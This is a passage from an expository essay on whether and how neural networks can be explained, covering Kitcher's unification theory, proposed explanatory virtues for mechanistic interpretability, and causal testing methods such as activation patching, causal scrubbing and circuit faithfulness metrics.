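Kitcher's theory allows for inexact derivations. Galileo derived that a gun on flat ground fires furthest at an angle of 45 degrees. The derivation ignores air resistance, bumps in the ground and the inside of the barrel. Kitcher thinks it still explains how real guns behave, as long as it comes with an estimate of how much the neglected factors matter. Similarly, a derivation of a network's approximate weights could explain the network if researchers also showed that the differences from the actual weights hardly affect its outputs.

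At least one small network seems to satisfy Prasetya's exception. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* discusses a transformer trained on clock arithmetic, in which researchers found a single algorithm that handles every pair of numbers. Prasetya's claim about AI systems in general is therefore too strong. Researchers can't tell from the number of weights in a network whether there are a few principles behind them, so they have to examine the network itself.

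### Do less unifying derivations still explain?

Erasmus and Brunet grant that adding millions of weights to an argument can make a body of explanations less unified, but they hold that the argument is still an explanation. The longer derivation may no longer belong to the set of arguments that unifies best, but it belongs to some less unifying set, and they think a unificationist should count the members of that set as explanations too. They add that Kitcher takes all explanation to be deductive, and that Prasetya has already conceded that complexity doesn't stop a deductive argument from explaining.

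For Kitcher, a derivation is an acceptable ideal explanation only if it belongs to the explanatory store, which he defines as the set of derivations that best unifies our beliefs. So although he claims that all explanations are deductive, he doesn't count every deduction as an explanation. For example, we can validly derive a tower's height from its shadow, and that derivation belongs to a set that unifies our beliefs to some extent. If that were enough, the shadow would explain the height, which is the result Kitcher wanted to avoid.

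Kitcher does allow that an everyday answer to a why-question can be just part of a derivation from the explanatory store, and that a strictly false derivation can explain as an idealization. But neither allowance makes a derivation explanatory merely because it is valid and belongs to some unifying set. Erasmus and Brunet may be right that unimpressive explanations are still explanations, but Kitcher's account doesn't support that claim.

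But Kitcher's text also poses a problem for Prasetya, who asks whether the premises are few enough, as if there were a fixed threshold. Kitcher asks only whether another set of derivations does better. If nobody has a more unified way to derive the classifier's labels, removing the weight-by-weight derivations from the store would save one pattern but lose every conclusion about the outputs of this network and others like it.

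The philosopher David Lewis asked Kitcher what would happen if the world turned out not to be unified. Kitcher answered that the search for unity might end in a store with a great many patterns, and that the derivations in it would still be the correct explanations. A neural network might be a part of the world that isn't unified. If so, the straightforward explanation does explain the network's labels, at least until someone finds a better one.

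The second part of Erasmus and Brunet's reply is about theories instead of single explanations. They suggest that research methods can serve as argument patterns. Researchers use gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, to train many kinds of network, and they can approximate many kinds with decision trees. The ResNet-18 design also works for a variety of tasks and can sort images into over 1,000 categories. Erasmus and Brunet concede that AI may not yet have its Newton or Darwin, but they see "at least a modicum of unification" in such methods.

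Gradient descent fits Kitcher's definition, because the weights follow from the procedure, the data and the starting values. Decision trees fit it less well. If researchers approximate 50 networks with 50 trees, the trees may not share a single branch, just as 50 tissues viewed through the same microscope may not share the same structure. Unification in Kitcher's sense requires the same premises and steps to recur across the explanations, as they would if all 50 networks recognised cars by combining wheels with windows.

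### Objections to unificationism

Both sides in this exchange take unificationism seriously, but many philosophers don't. Bangu (2016) tries to revive it in *Scientific explanation and understanding* and reports that most philosophers now think the causal account has won.

The dispute centres on the tower and its shadow. Kitcher argues that an object's origin and history are a better basis for deriving its size than its shadow is, because everything has an origin and a history, but objects in the dark cast no shadow. A critic could appeal to the shadow an object would cast if someone lit it. But a sheet of clear glass would first need a coat of paint, a lamp would need something to block its own light, and the lining of an embryo's gut would have to be cut out and unrolled. Kitcher replies that "the shadow it would cast" therefore names many different properties, so his ban on artificial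 terms applies. He also claims that our beliefs about causes come from the patterns that best unify our other beliefs, not the other way round.

Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that the theory cannot account for the direction of explanation at all. Gijsbers develops a similar idea by reversing Kitcher's pattern, in which we derive an object's present size from its past size. In the reversed pattern, we derive the past size from the present one and the changes in between. The known fundamental laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so given full information, we can derive as many conclusions with the reversed pattern as with the original. Unification therefore can't establish that the past explains the present.

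This objection has less force for many neural networks, because derivations often run forwards through a network but not backwards. The car detector's activation is 0 when there are only wheels and also when there are only windows, so nobody can recover its inputs from its output. Researchers can also settle the matter more directly, because changing an activation within a single run can alter later activations but not earlier ones. But this is evidence about causes, which Kitcher wanted to derive from unification.

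Gijsbers also argues that a unifying generalization can be a coincidence. Suppose the only surviving record of a town lists each resident's clubs and whether he was bald, and every member of the Rotary club was bald. If the club was large, deriving each member's baldness from his membership unifies the record, but joining the club doesn't cause baldness. Similarly, suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of its images, and the classifier labels all of them dense. We could derive many labels from the generalization that the network labels marked images dense, but if the network ignores the mark, that generalization doesn't explain any of them.

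So unification is not sufficient for explanation. Gijsbers argues it isn't necessary either, because some explanations make our knowledge less unified. For example, Max Planck explained the radiation from hot objects by supposing that light comes in packets. This supposition broke many of the connections physicists had made using the wave theory of light. Gijsbers thinks people prefer unifying explanations because their premises are easier to believe, not because they explain better.

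In a case closer to neural networks, an engineer might trace a chatbot's bizarre answer to one damaged weight. The damage seems to explain the answer even if it affected nothing else. Kitcher can reply that the damaged weight fills a blank in a pattern that also yields all the chatbot's normal answers. The filling is peculiar but the pattern isn't, so the case shows only that an explanation can include an isolated fact. Planck's case is harder for him, at least if the packets explained the radiation before physicists had restored the connections that the packets had broken.

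Critics also object that if only the best-unifying set contains explanations, as Kitcher holds, a derivation that unifies almost as well explains nothing. Gijsbers argues that the theory doesn't account for how many explanations a single fact can have. It would be strange if the straightforward explanation of the classifier's labels stopped explaining them once someone discovered a circuit that accounts for them with fewer patterns, as the theory allows.

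Kitcher can avoid some of these cases through explanation extension. If the circuit's premises follow from the weights, the two accounts can form one long derivation, as chemical formulas and quantum mechanics do. This doesn't work when neither account follows from the other. It is more plausible that both accounts explain the behaviour and one explains it better. Unification would then be a merit in an explanation rather than what makes it an explanation.

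### Three things that can be unified

People who ask whether neural networks allow unified explanations may be asking about the network's own computation, our explanations of one network, or explanations that cover many networks, and the answer can differ for each.

A network's own computation is unified if one procedure handles all of its inputs. Freeborn compares two students preparing for an arithmetic test. One memorises 7 + 5 = 12, 13 + 9 = 22 and so on as separate facts, while the other learns to line up the digits and carry. Freeborn argues that networks usually end up like the first student and become like the second only under certain conditions. Whether a network's computation is unified doesn't depend on anyone explaining it. Kitcher's terms apply here only by analogy, as Freeborn acknowledges, because a network doesn't derive statements from accepted beliefs. Kitcher suspected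 that logical derivation might prove "a ham-fisted way" to describe unification, and thought work on AI might suggest a better one.

An explanation can derive many of a network's behaviours from a few patterns even when the network computes each one separately. Suppose the device that displays the larger of two digits looks up each answer in a memory with 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. The rule "it displays the larger of its inputs" correctly predicts every output, but the device never compares the digits. Damage to one entry would change one output, while damage to a mechanism that compares digits would probably change many. The reverse can also happen, when a network applies one procedure to every input but researchers have only a list of its weights.

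In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz argues that users mainly need a model's answers, and the reasons it offers for them, to be consistent and to rest on few principles. A chatbot could meet this standard while using many unrelated mechanisms to produce its answers, so consistent answers are weak evidence of a unified computation.

Prasetya's comparison with Newton is largely about explanations that cover many networks. Newtonian mechanics explains many systems with the same few patterns, whereas a list of weights applies to a single trained model. Erasmus and Brunet's examples of shared methods address the same concern. But a pattern that covers thousands of networks can reveal little about any one of them. Gradient descent may help explain how each network got its weights, but a hospital would still not know which features of a mammogram its classifier uses.

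## What makes one explanation of a network better than another?

If unification is only one merit of an explanation, we need to know what the others are and how much each one counts. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list merits for explanations in mechanistic interpretability. They were responding to a case where researchers had proposed two explanations of the same model that both looked sound but contradicted each other, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

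The list applies only to explanations that already count as mechanistic. In their work on the philosophy of explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network alone. A chatbot is a larger system, in which other software picks each token from the model's probabilities and may search the web or call a second model. Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, and someone who explains an answer by reading that text is explaining the system. Requiring a model-level explanation can therefore leave out causes of the behaviour people see, because they use the whole system. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from a web page, for example, its weights are only part of the reason.

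An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. This condition also excludes LIME, whose weighted sum is not part of the network, even if Fleisher is right that LIME helps people understand. A circuit meets the condition because the components it mentions are in the network, even though it leaves out most of the others.

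It is harder to say whether a feature is there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents wheels if researchers can tell from it whether an image contains wheels, if removing that information makes the network do worse, and if copying the pattern into a run on an image without wheels makes the network more likely to treat the image as having them. For whole explanations, they borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend the reality of electrons. It would be a miracle if an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer were nowhere near the truth. They think the explanation of the clock-arithmetic network meets this standard, but admit that some others don't predict the activations as well.

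A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. This excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks. It also excludes explanations by purpose ("the heart is there to pump blood") and explanations that only cite a law ("the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated"). A mechanistic explanation of the rod's expansion would be that heat makes its atoms vibrate more, which pushes them further apart. So a deduction that meets Hempel's criteria for an explanation may still not be causal-mechanistic.

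A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" can't be falsified because it is compatible with any weather. "This attention head helps with grammar" is almost as hard to refute unless it also specifies which sentences the model will get wrong when researchers ablate the head.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that research outside these limits is less useful. The four conditions also admit many explanations, including the straightforward explanation of a network. If something is wrong with that explanation, it must be something the conditions don't cover.

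### The explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a property of explanations a virtue if it is a reliable sign of truth. They draw these virtues from four views of science.

On the Bayesian view, scientists hold theories with degrees of confidence, which they revise as evidence comes in. An explanation's accuracy is the probability it gives to the data researchers already have. Its prior is how probable it was to begin with, given background knowledge. Its precision is how narrowly it restricts what could happen. "Dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall".

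Accuracy has two parts. Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation accounts for each observation separately, and co-explanation measures how much it gains by connecting them. Suppose an explanation states that two features are either both active or both inactive, with equal chances, and researchers then find both active. The explanation gave each observation a probability of ½, so if they were unrelated, the pair would have a probability of ¼. But it gave the pair a probability of ½. The co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio between these numbers:

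log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit

Precision divides in the same way into power, which concerns single observations, and unification, which concerns the connections among them. Power and unification are the earlier quantities averaged over the data researchers might see, instead of computed from the data they have.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five grounds for choosing a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Consistency means freedom from contradiction, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat scope as unification. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Something can be simple by one of these measures and not by another. For example, the first million digits of π take many bits to write out, but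 a short program can print them.

An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that nobody had when they devised it. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse agreed with the prediction. In machine learning, the nearest equivalent is performance on a test set that researchers kept out of training.

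The physicist David Deutsch added that good explanations are hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter arrives everywhere at once, which is false. But one could replace either goddess without changing any of its predictions. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. No part of this can change without changing what it predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score on

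log(accuracy) − complexity

The myth fails this test because the shorter claim "it gets cold once a year" predicts the same weather without the goddesses.

The fourth view, the nomological one, comes from Hempel and Oppenheim. Its virtue is lawfulness, which an explanation of a network has if it appeals to principles that hold for neural networks in general. Appealing to a law can make a mechanistic explanation better, though a law alone isn't a mechanistic explanation.

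Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important qualities in an explanation. They argue for this mostly with examples of what goes wrong without them. Conspiracy theories do very well on descriptiveness and co-explanation, because they account for odd details that the official story leaves out and connect them through a hidden cause. They do badly on simplicity, since believers have to keep adding assumptions to explain away contrary evidence. Fruitfulness matters because anyone can adjust an explanation to fit data they have already seen. An explanation that is hard to vary leaves less room for this.

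Unification is not among these three. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a failure to unify as one fault, which an explanation's other merits may outweigh, whereas Kitcher holds that a derivation explains nothing unless it belongs to the most unifying set.

### Scoring the straightforward explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply their list to the straightforward explanation and find that it has about half of the virtues.

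| Virtue | Does it have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, descriptiveness, precision, power | Yes | It represents the model completely |
| Consistency | Yes | It contains no contradictions |
| Co-explanation, unification | No | It treats every input separately |
| Prior | No | It makes no use of background knowledge |
| Simplicity | No | It compresses nothing |
| Fruitfulness | No | It gives no new predictions |
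| Hard to vary | No | A small change to one weight rarely affects performance |
| Lawfulness | No | It contains no general principles |

Some of these scores fit the trace of a single run, and others fit the full set of weights. The trace for one mammogram isn't fruitful, because it yields no predictions about the next one, but it isn't a complete representation of the model either. The weights are complete, but anyone who has them can also run the network on a new mammogram and predict perfectly the label it will give. The paper defines fruitfulness as the probability an explanation gives to new data, so the weights should get the highest possible score for it.

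The low score for unification has a similar problem. In the earlier example of the device that displays the larger of two digits, the lookup table and the rule both give every correct output a probability of 1. The probability of all 100 outputs together is then also 1, so the formula for co-explanation gives both explanations a score of 0, the logarithm of 1 ÷ 1, although only the rule unifies the outputs. The formula gives higher scores to explanations that connect uncertain observations, but nothing a working network does is uncertain once its input is known. To capture the difference between the table and the rule, we have to compare their lengths.

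Whether the weights are hard to vary depends on how precisely we want to predict the output. Rounding one weight from 0.3127 to 0.3 shortens the explanation and will probably leave every label the same, but it will slightly change many of the probabilities that determine the labels.

The clearest failure is therefore simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also single out when they sum up the case.

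### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also rate four methods that researchers use to produce or assess explanations. The ratings reflect which qualities each method rewards, so a method rated low for unification could still produce a unifying explanation by chance.

The crudest method is clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups and assumes that the network treats every member of a group like a typical one. It is falsifiable, and researchers can make it simpler by using fewer groups. But it doesn't describe any causes, so it isn't mechanistic.

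Sparse autoencoders do better. Researchers judge them mainly on simplicity and on accuracy, meaning how well the features reproduce the original activations. They also offer some co-explanation, because one dictionary of features has to serve every input. Their weakness is that the results are easy to vary. Some features help reproduce the activations but hardly affect what the model does next, so they could be different without anyone noticing. Researchers can also keep enlarging the dictionary with no clear reason to stop.

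The choice of simplicity measure matters here. The usual measure is the number of features active at once, a form of parsimony. An autoencoder can do well on it by splitting one feature into several narrower ones, since only one of them needs to be active at a time. In earlier work with two colleagues, Ayonrinde instead measured the number of bits needed to describe the activations. On this measure, a bigger dictionary counts against an explanation, because it takes more bits to specify one entry among a million than one among a thousand. This discouraged needless splitting and gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

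Circuits rate well on causes and falsifiability, since researchers test them by intervening on the network. They rate poorly on unification, co-explanation and lawfulness. Researchers usually look for one circuit per task, and they get no credit for finding that two tasks share components. There are also no general principles about which circuits to expect in a network. One exception is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. Models seem to reuse it for many tasks.

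Ayonrinde and Jaburi give their highest praise to compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's performance and so favour explanations that are both accurate and short. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

They worry that the field is collecting facts without building theories. Someone who lists every feature in a model may be like a biologist who names every species of beetle in a forest without learning how the beetles evolved or what they eat. They don't count unification among the most important virtues, but because of this worry they name it as one of the three directions in which the field most needs to improve, along with simplicity and general principles. They also suggest that unification may just be compression when there are many things to explain. On that view, unification matters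 to someone who wants a short explanation of a whole model, but not of a single output.

### Explaining how the whole system works

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, judge an explanation by a single standard, which is whether it reveals the system's functional organisation, meaning which parts matter, what each one does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. They contrast this with what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop separate tools for separate audiences. LIME, for instance, can show a loan applicant which facts counted against her. Kästner and Crook accept that such tools are useful, but argue that however many of these answers researchers collect, they won't explain how the system works or show how it will behave in untested situations.

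Their main example of the danger is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. A saliency map would highlight the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explanation, which is fruitful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases.

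Kästner and Crook think that researchers should study networks as biologists study organisms. This means breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions, finding the part that performs each one, and then trying to put the system back together. The best example is the work by Olah's group on the about 50,000 parameters, spread over five layers, that InceptionV1 uses to detect curves. Early neurons respond to edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the last ones combine those into curves. To check that the last neurons weren't just recognising particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings. The neurons responded to all of them. One of the researchers then used the explanation to set the weights of an empty network by hand, and that network responded to images much as the original did.

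Rebuilding a mechanism is a demanding test, because someone who has misunderstood a step will probably build something that doesn't work. But the curve detector is one part of the early layers of one image classifier, so explaining it doesn't explain how the whole system works. Kästner and Crook present it only as proof that such detailed explanations are possible. They also respond to the objection that nobody could do this for a model with 175 billion parameters. Researchers don't have to examine every parameter, they argue, because the same patterns recur in many places and a fairly abstract description is often enough. They also hope that findings about one language model will carry over to others. These replies depend on networks being organised in a way that allows short descriptions, which researchers would have to test by experiment. A network that handled each case separately would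 also have a functional organisation, but describing it might take as long as listing the weights.

### Choosing parts and levels

To describe how the parts of a network work together, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. Many of the obvious candidates (neurons, attention heads and layers) have no single function, so researchers look for other ways to divide networks up. Some hope to find the one correct way, which they describe as carving the network at its joints.

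*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is probably no single correct way to divide a network into parts. In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuroscientist who studies a brain circuit may treat the firing of a cell as a single step, while a colleague explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both describe real mechanisms, and which matters more depends on what the scientist wants to know. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

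This seems to conflict with the requirement that explanations refer to real things, and even more with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to uncover. The first conflict mostly disappears, because a description of attention heads and a description of individual weights can both be true of the same network, as long as the heads are described as doing what their weights make them do. The second is harder to remove. If the ideal explanation is unique, there must be a best level at which to state it, and an argument that successful explanations are unlikely to be far from the truth doesn't show that such a level exists.

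This pluralism allows several explanations at different levels, but not two that contradict each other about the same part. If one researcher says that a group of neurons adds two numbers and another says that it looks up the answer in memory, their different goals can't make them both right.

Williams and colleagues also point out that "feature" can mean either a property of the input, such as being a curve, or the pattern of activity inside the network that represents that property. Researchers can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, they may correctly find that a model encodes which language a text is in but misidentify the direction that carries this information.

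### When the virtues conflict

The more accurate of two explanations is often longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers should therefore aim for the Pareto frontier, the set of explanations that cannot improve in one respect without getting worse in another.

The faulty version of the device displays 0 for three of the 100 pairs of digits. The lookup table is not on the frontier, because the rule with three exceptions is just as accurate and much shorter. But the plain rule, "it displays the larger digit", is shorter still and correct for the other 97 pairs. Both rules are on the frontier, so the frontier gives no reason to prefer either one. The problem gets worse as more virtues are considered, because a poor explanation can stay on the frontier by being the best on just one of them. Kitcher's way of ranking sets of derivations had the same problem.

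The formula for being hard to vary can sometimes fill this gap, because it subtracts complexity from the logarithm of accuracy. If we measure both in bits, one extra bit of length cancels out one bit of accuracy. Suppose we restate the plain rule to say that the device displays the larger digit 97% of the time, and otherwise any of the other nine digits with equal probability. The 100 outputs then have a log-probability of about −29 bits. Specifying the three exceptional pairs, and that the device displays 0 for them, adds about 21 bits to the rule but raises the log-probability to 0, so the rule with exceptions scores higher. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the formula only to test whether small edits would improve an explanation, and it doesn't take fruitfulness or lawfulness into account.

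Their more general answer is that the right balance depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who has to guarantee that the device is safe needs the exceptions, while someone who wants a rough idea of what it does can leave them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that researchers must also choose how to measure precision, and that this choice too reflects their values.

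This is a good answer for anyone who knows what they need, but it fits badly with the claim that virtues are signs of truth. We already know that the straightforward explanation is true, since it records what the network computed, so its length can't be evidence against it. If it is still a bad explanation, simplicity must matter for some other reason, most likely because people can't use an explanation that they can't take in. Brevity alone may not make an explanation easy to take in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a file into a zip archive makes it shorter but no easier to understand, and they suggest that another virtue might be letting a reader look up one part of an explanation without decoding the rest.

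Simplicity may still be a sign of truth when researchers are guessing at a network's algorithm. The two contradictory explanations that prompted the list were guesses of this kind. Choosing between them based on the researcher's goals would be a mistake, because those goals don't affect which algorithm the network runs. A researcher could reasonably start with the simpler explanation, but to find out whether it is correct, she would need to find an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results.

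## How is an explanation tested, and can rival explanations both pass?

To look for such an intervention, researchers set an activation to a value of their choice and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The reasoning behind these experiments comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event depends causally on another if it would happen when the other happens and would not happen otherwise. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, turn this idea into a measurement. They choose a number *m* that summarises the output and compare it across two runs on the same input *x*:

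indirect effect = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

In the ordinary run, the part of the network under study, *z*, has its natural activation *z*₁. In the other run, the researcher sets *z* to *z*₂, which is what "do" means. For example, the made-up car detector's activation is 1 when its wheel input is 2 and its window input is 1. Setting the window input to 0 lowers the activation to 0, so the window input has an indirect effect of 1. The field's tests differ mainly in how researchers choose *z*₂ and what they expect to happen.

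### Removing parts and restoring them

In ablation, *z*₂ is a value that carries no information about the task. The simplest choice is zero, but later layers may depend on a component's usual level of activity even when that level has nothing to do with the task. Researchers therefore often use the component's average over many inputs (mean ablation) or its activation on a different input (resample ablation). Both remove information that varies between inputs and keep information that is the same for every input.

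Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the component. This doesn't show that the component performs the behaviour. Removing a radio's power supply silences it, but the power supply doesn't select the station. Ablation can also miss components that the network uses. If two components do the same job, ablating only one of them may change nothing.

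*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as involving three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a normal prompt, such as the earlier sentence that mentions Mary once and John twice and should end with "Mary". In the corrupted run, it reads a similar prompt without the information the task depends on, such as one with three unrelated names. In the third run, the researcher repeats one of the first two but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the other. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer "Mary".

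The two directions of patching can give different results. If the network needs both of two components, corrupting either one makes the answer wrong, but restoring only one doesn't correct it. If either component is enough, restoring one corrects the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change it. So a researcher who patches in only one direction can miss components that matter.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, and it lists several assumptions for patching. One is that the patched activation doesn't switch on a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. If it does, the experiment may reveal something the network can do but ordinarily doesn't.

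### Predicting the result of a swap

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. An interchange intervention tests a claim about what the component computes. Researchers replace its activation with the one it has on another input, then check whether the network gives the exact output the claim predicts.

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the sum at a certain place, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), which give outputs of 6 and 15. In the source run, that place should hold 4 + 5 = 9. The researcher copies the activation from there into the same place in the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs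 12.

An output of 12 would rule out some alternatives. The output would still be 6 if the network did not use the place, and 15 if the place held the sum of all three numbers. But the place might hold the sum of the last two numbers, which is 11 for the source input, and 1 + 11 is also 12. A different source input can separate these hypotheses.

| What the place holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 7) |
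|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables has a matching place in the network, and changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the activations at that place. Researchers usually can't try every pair of inputs, so they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of the swaps they tried for which the network's output equals the algorithm's:

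interchange intervention accuracy = matching swaps ÷ swaps tried

If the place held the sum of the last two numbers, the hypothesis that it held the sum of the first two would score 50% on the two swaps in the table. The network would still add perfectly, so nobody could discover that the hypothesis was wrong by checking the network's answers.

A high score justifies using the algorithm to predict the results of further swaps of the same kind, but it doesn't rule out another algorithm scoring as well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also objects that causal abstraction is all or nothing, whereas an explanation can be partly right. Interchange intervention accuracy does come in degrees, but a score of 90% could mean that the algorithm fails occasionally on all kinds of input or that it always fails on one important kind.

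### Swaps that should make no difference

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues complained in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that the field had done little work on measuring whether an interpretation explains a phenomenon well. Their method, set out in *Causal Scrubbing* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations can be replaced without changing the network's behaviour.

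If the place in the adding network holds only the sum of the first two numbers, its activation on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its activation on (0, 3, 7), because both sums are 3. Replacing the first activation with the second while the network runs on (1, 2, 3) should leave the output at 6. If the place instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the output will be 1 + 10 = 11. Activations that don't matter under the hypothesis may come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, making every replacement that the hypothesis allows, and then measures how well the network performs.

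Researchers often summarise the result as the percentage of the loss recovered, where loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the intact one, and 0% means it does as badly as when the replacements are completely random. Redwood used causal scrubbing to improve an explanation of how a small language model performs induction, which means continuing repeated sequences. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the work, the first hypothesis recovered 35% of the loss and a refined one recovered 86%.

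These percentages can make a hypothesis look better than it is. Redwood also studied a network that decides whether the brackets in a string are balanced. One hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed network still had a loss of 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the share of balanced strings in the data, would have had a loss of only 0.57.

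A false hypothesis can also pass. If scrubbing makes the predictions worse on half of the inputs and better by the same amount on the other half, the average doesn't change. Researchers can detect this by comparing the predictions before and after scrubbing on each input. This check doesn't catch a hypothesis that is unspecific. If someone claims that everything in the network matters, there is nothing to replace, so the network performs as before. A hypothesis that passes has probably not left out anything important for those inputs, but it may explain very little.

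### Three criteria for a circuit

Many researchers judge circuits by criteria proposed in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper sets out to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, identifies indirect objects. It describes a circuit of 26 heads that finds the names in a sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output.

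*F* is the correct name's score minus the other name's, averaged over many prompts. For the whole model, *M*, *F* was 3.56. To measure *F* for the circuit, *C*, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside *C* with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's performance, *F*(*C*), to be close to the model's, *F*(*M*). The difference |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

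A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, one of them alone would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit *C* and the model *M* to behave similarly when both lose the same components. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. If *C* is only one of the two identical circuits, removing all its components leaves nothing of *C*, but *M* still works.

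GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. After they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, it behaved like the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same function. But the circuit was still incomplete, because when they searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score.

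Minimality requires every component to matter. For each component *v*, there must be some set *K* of other components such that removing *v* clearly changes the score once *K* is gone. Removing *K* first matters because a component with a backup seems useless until the backup is gone too. Every head in the circuit passed, although removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the original.

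A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the 26 heads did. A test of faithfulness alone would therefore have ranked the less complete explanation higher. The 26 heads also do not perform the task by themselves. The researchers left the MLP layers running, and the model could no longer do the task when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first.

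The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model discards repeated names, repeating the correct name should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the correct name again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned the other name instead. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

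### Scores that depend on the method

The 87% figure depends on several choices that could easily have been different. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. When they retested the GPT-2 circuit, some methods gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

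The circuit's score depended on several choices, including whether the test ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, and whether it replaced their activations with averages or with activations from a single other prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher score than averaging first and then calculating the percentage. The results also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

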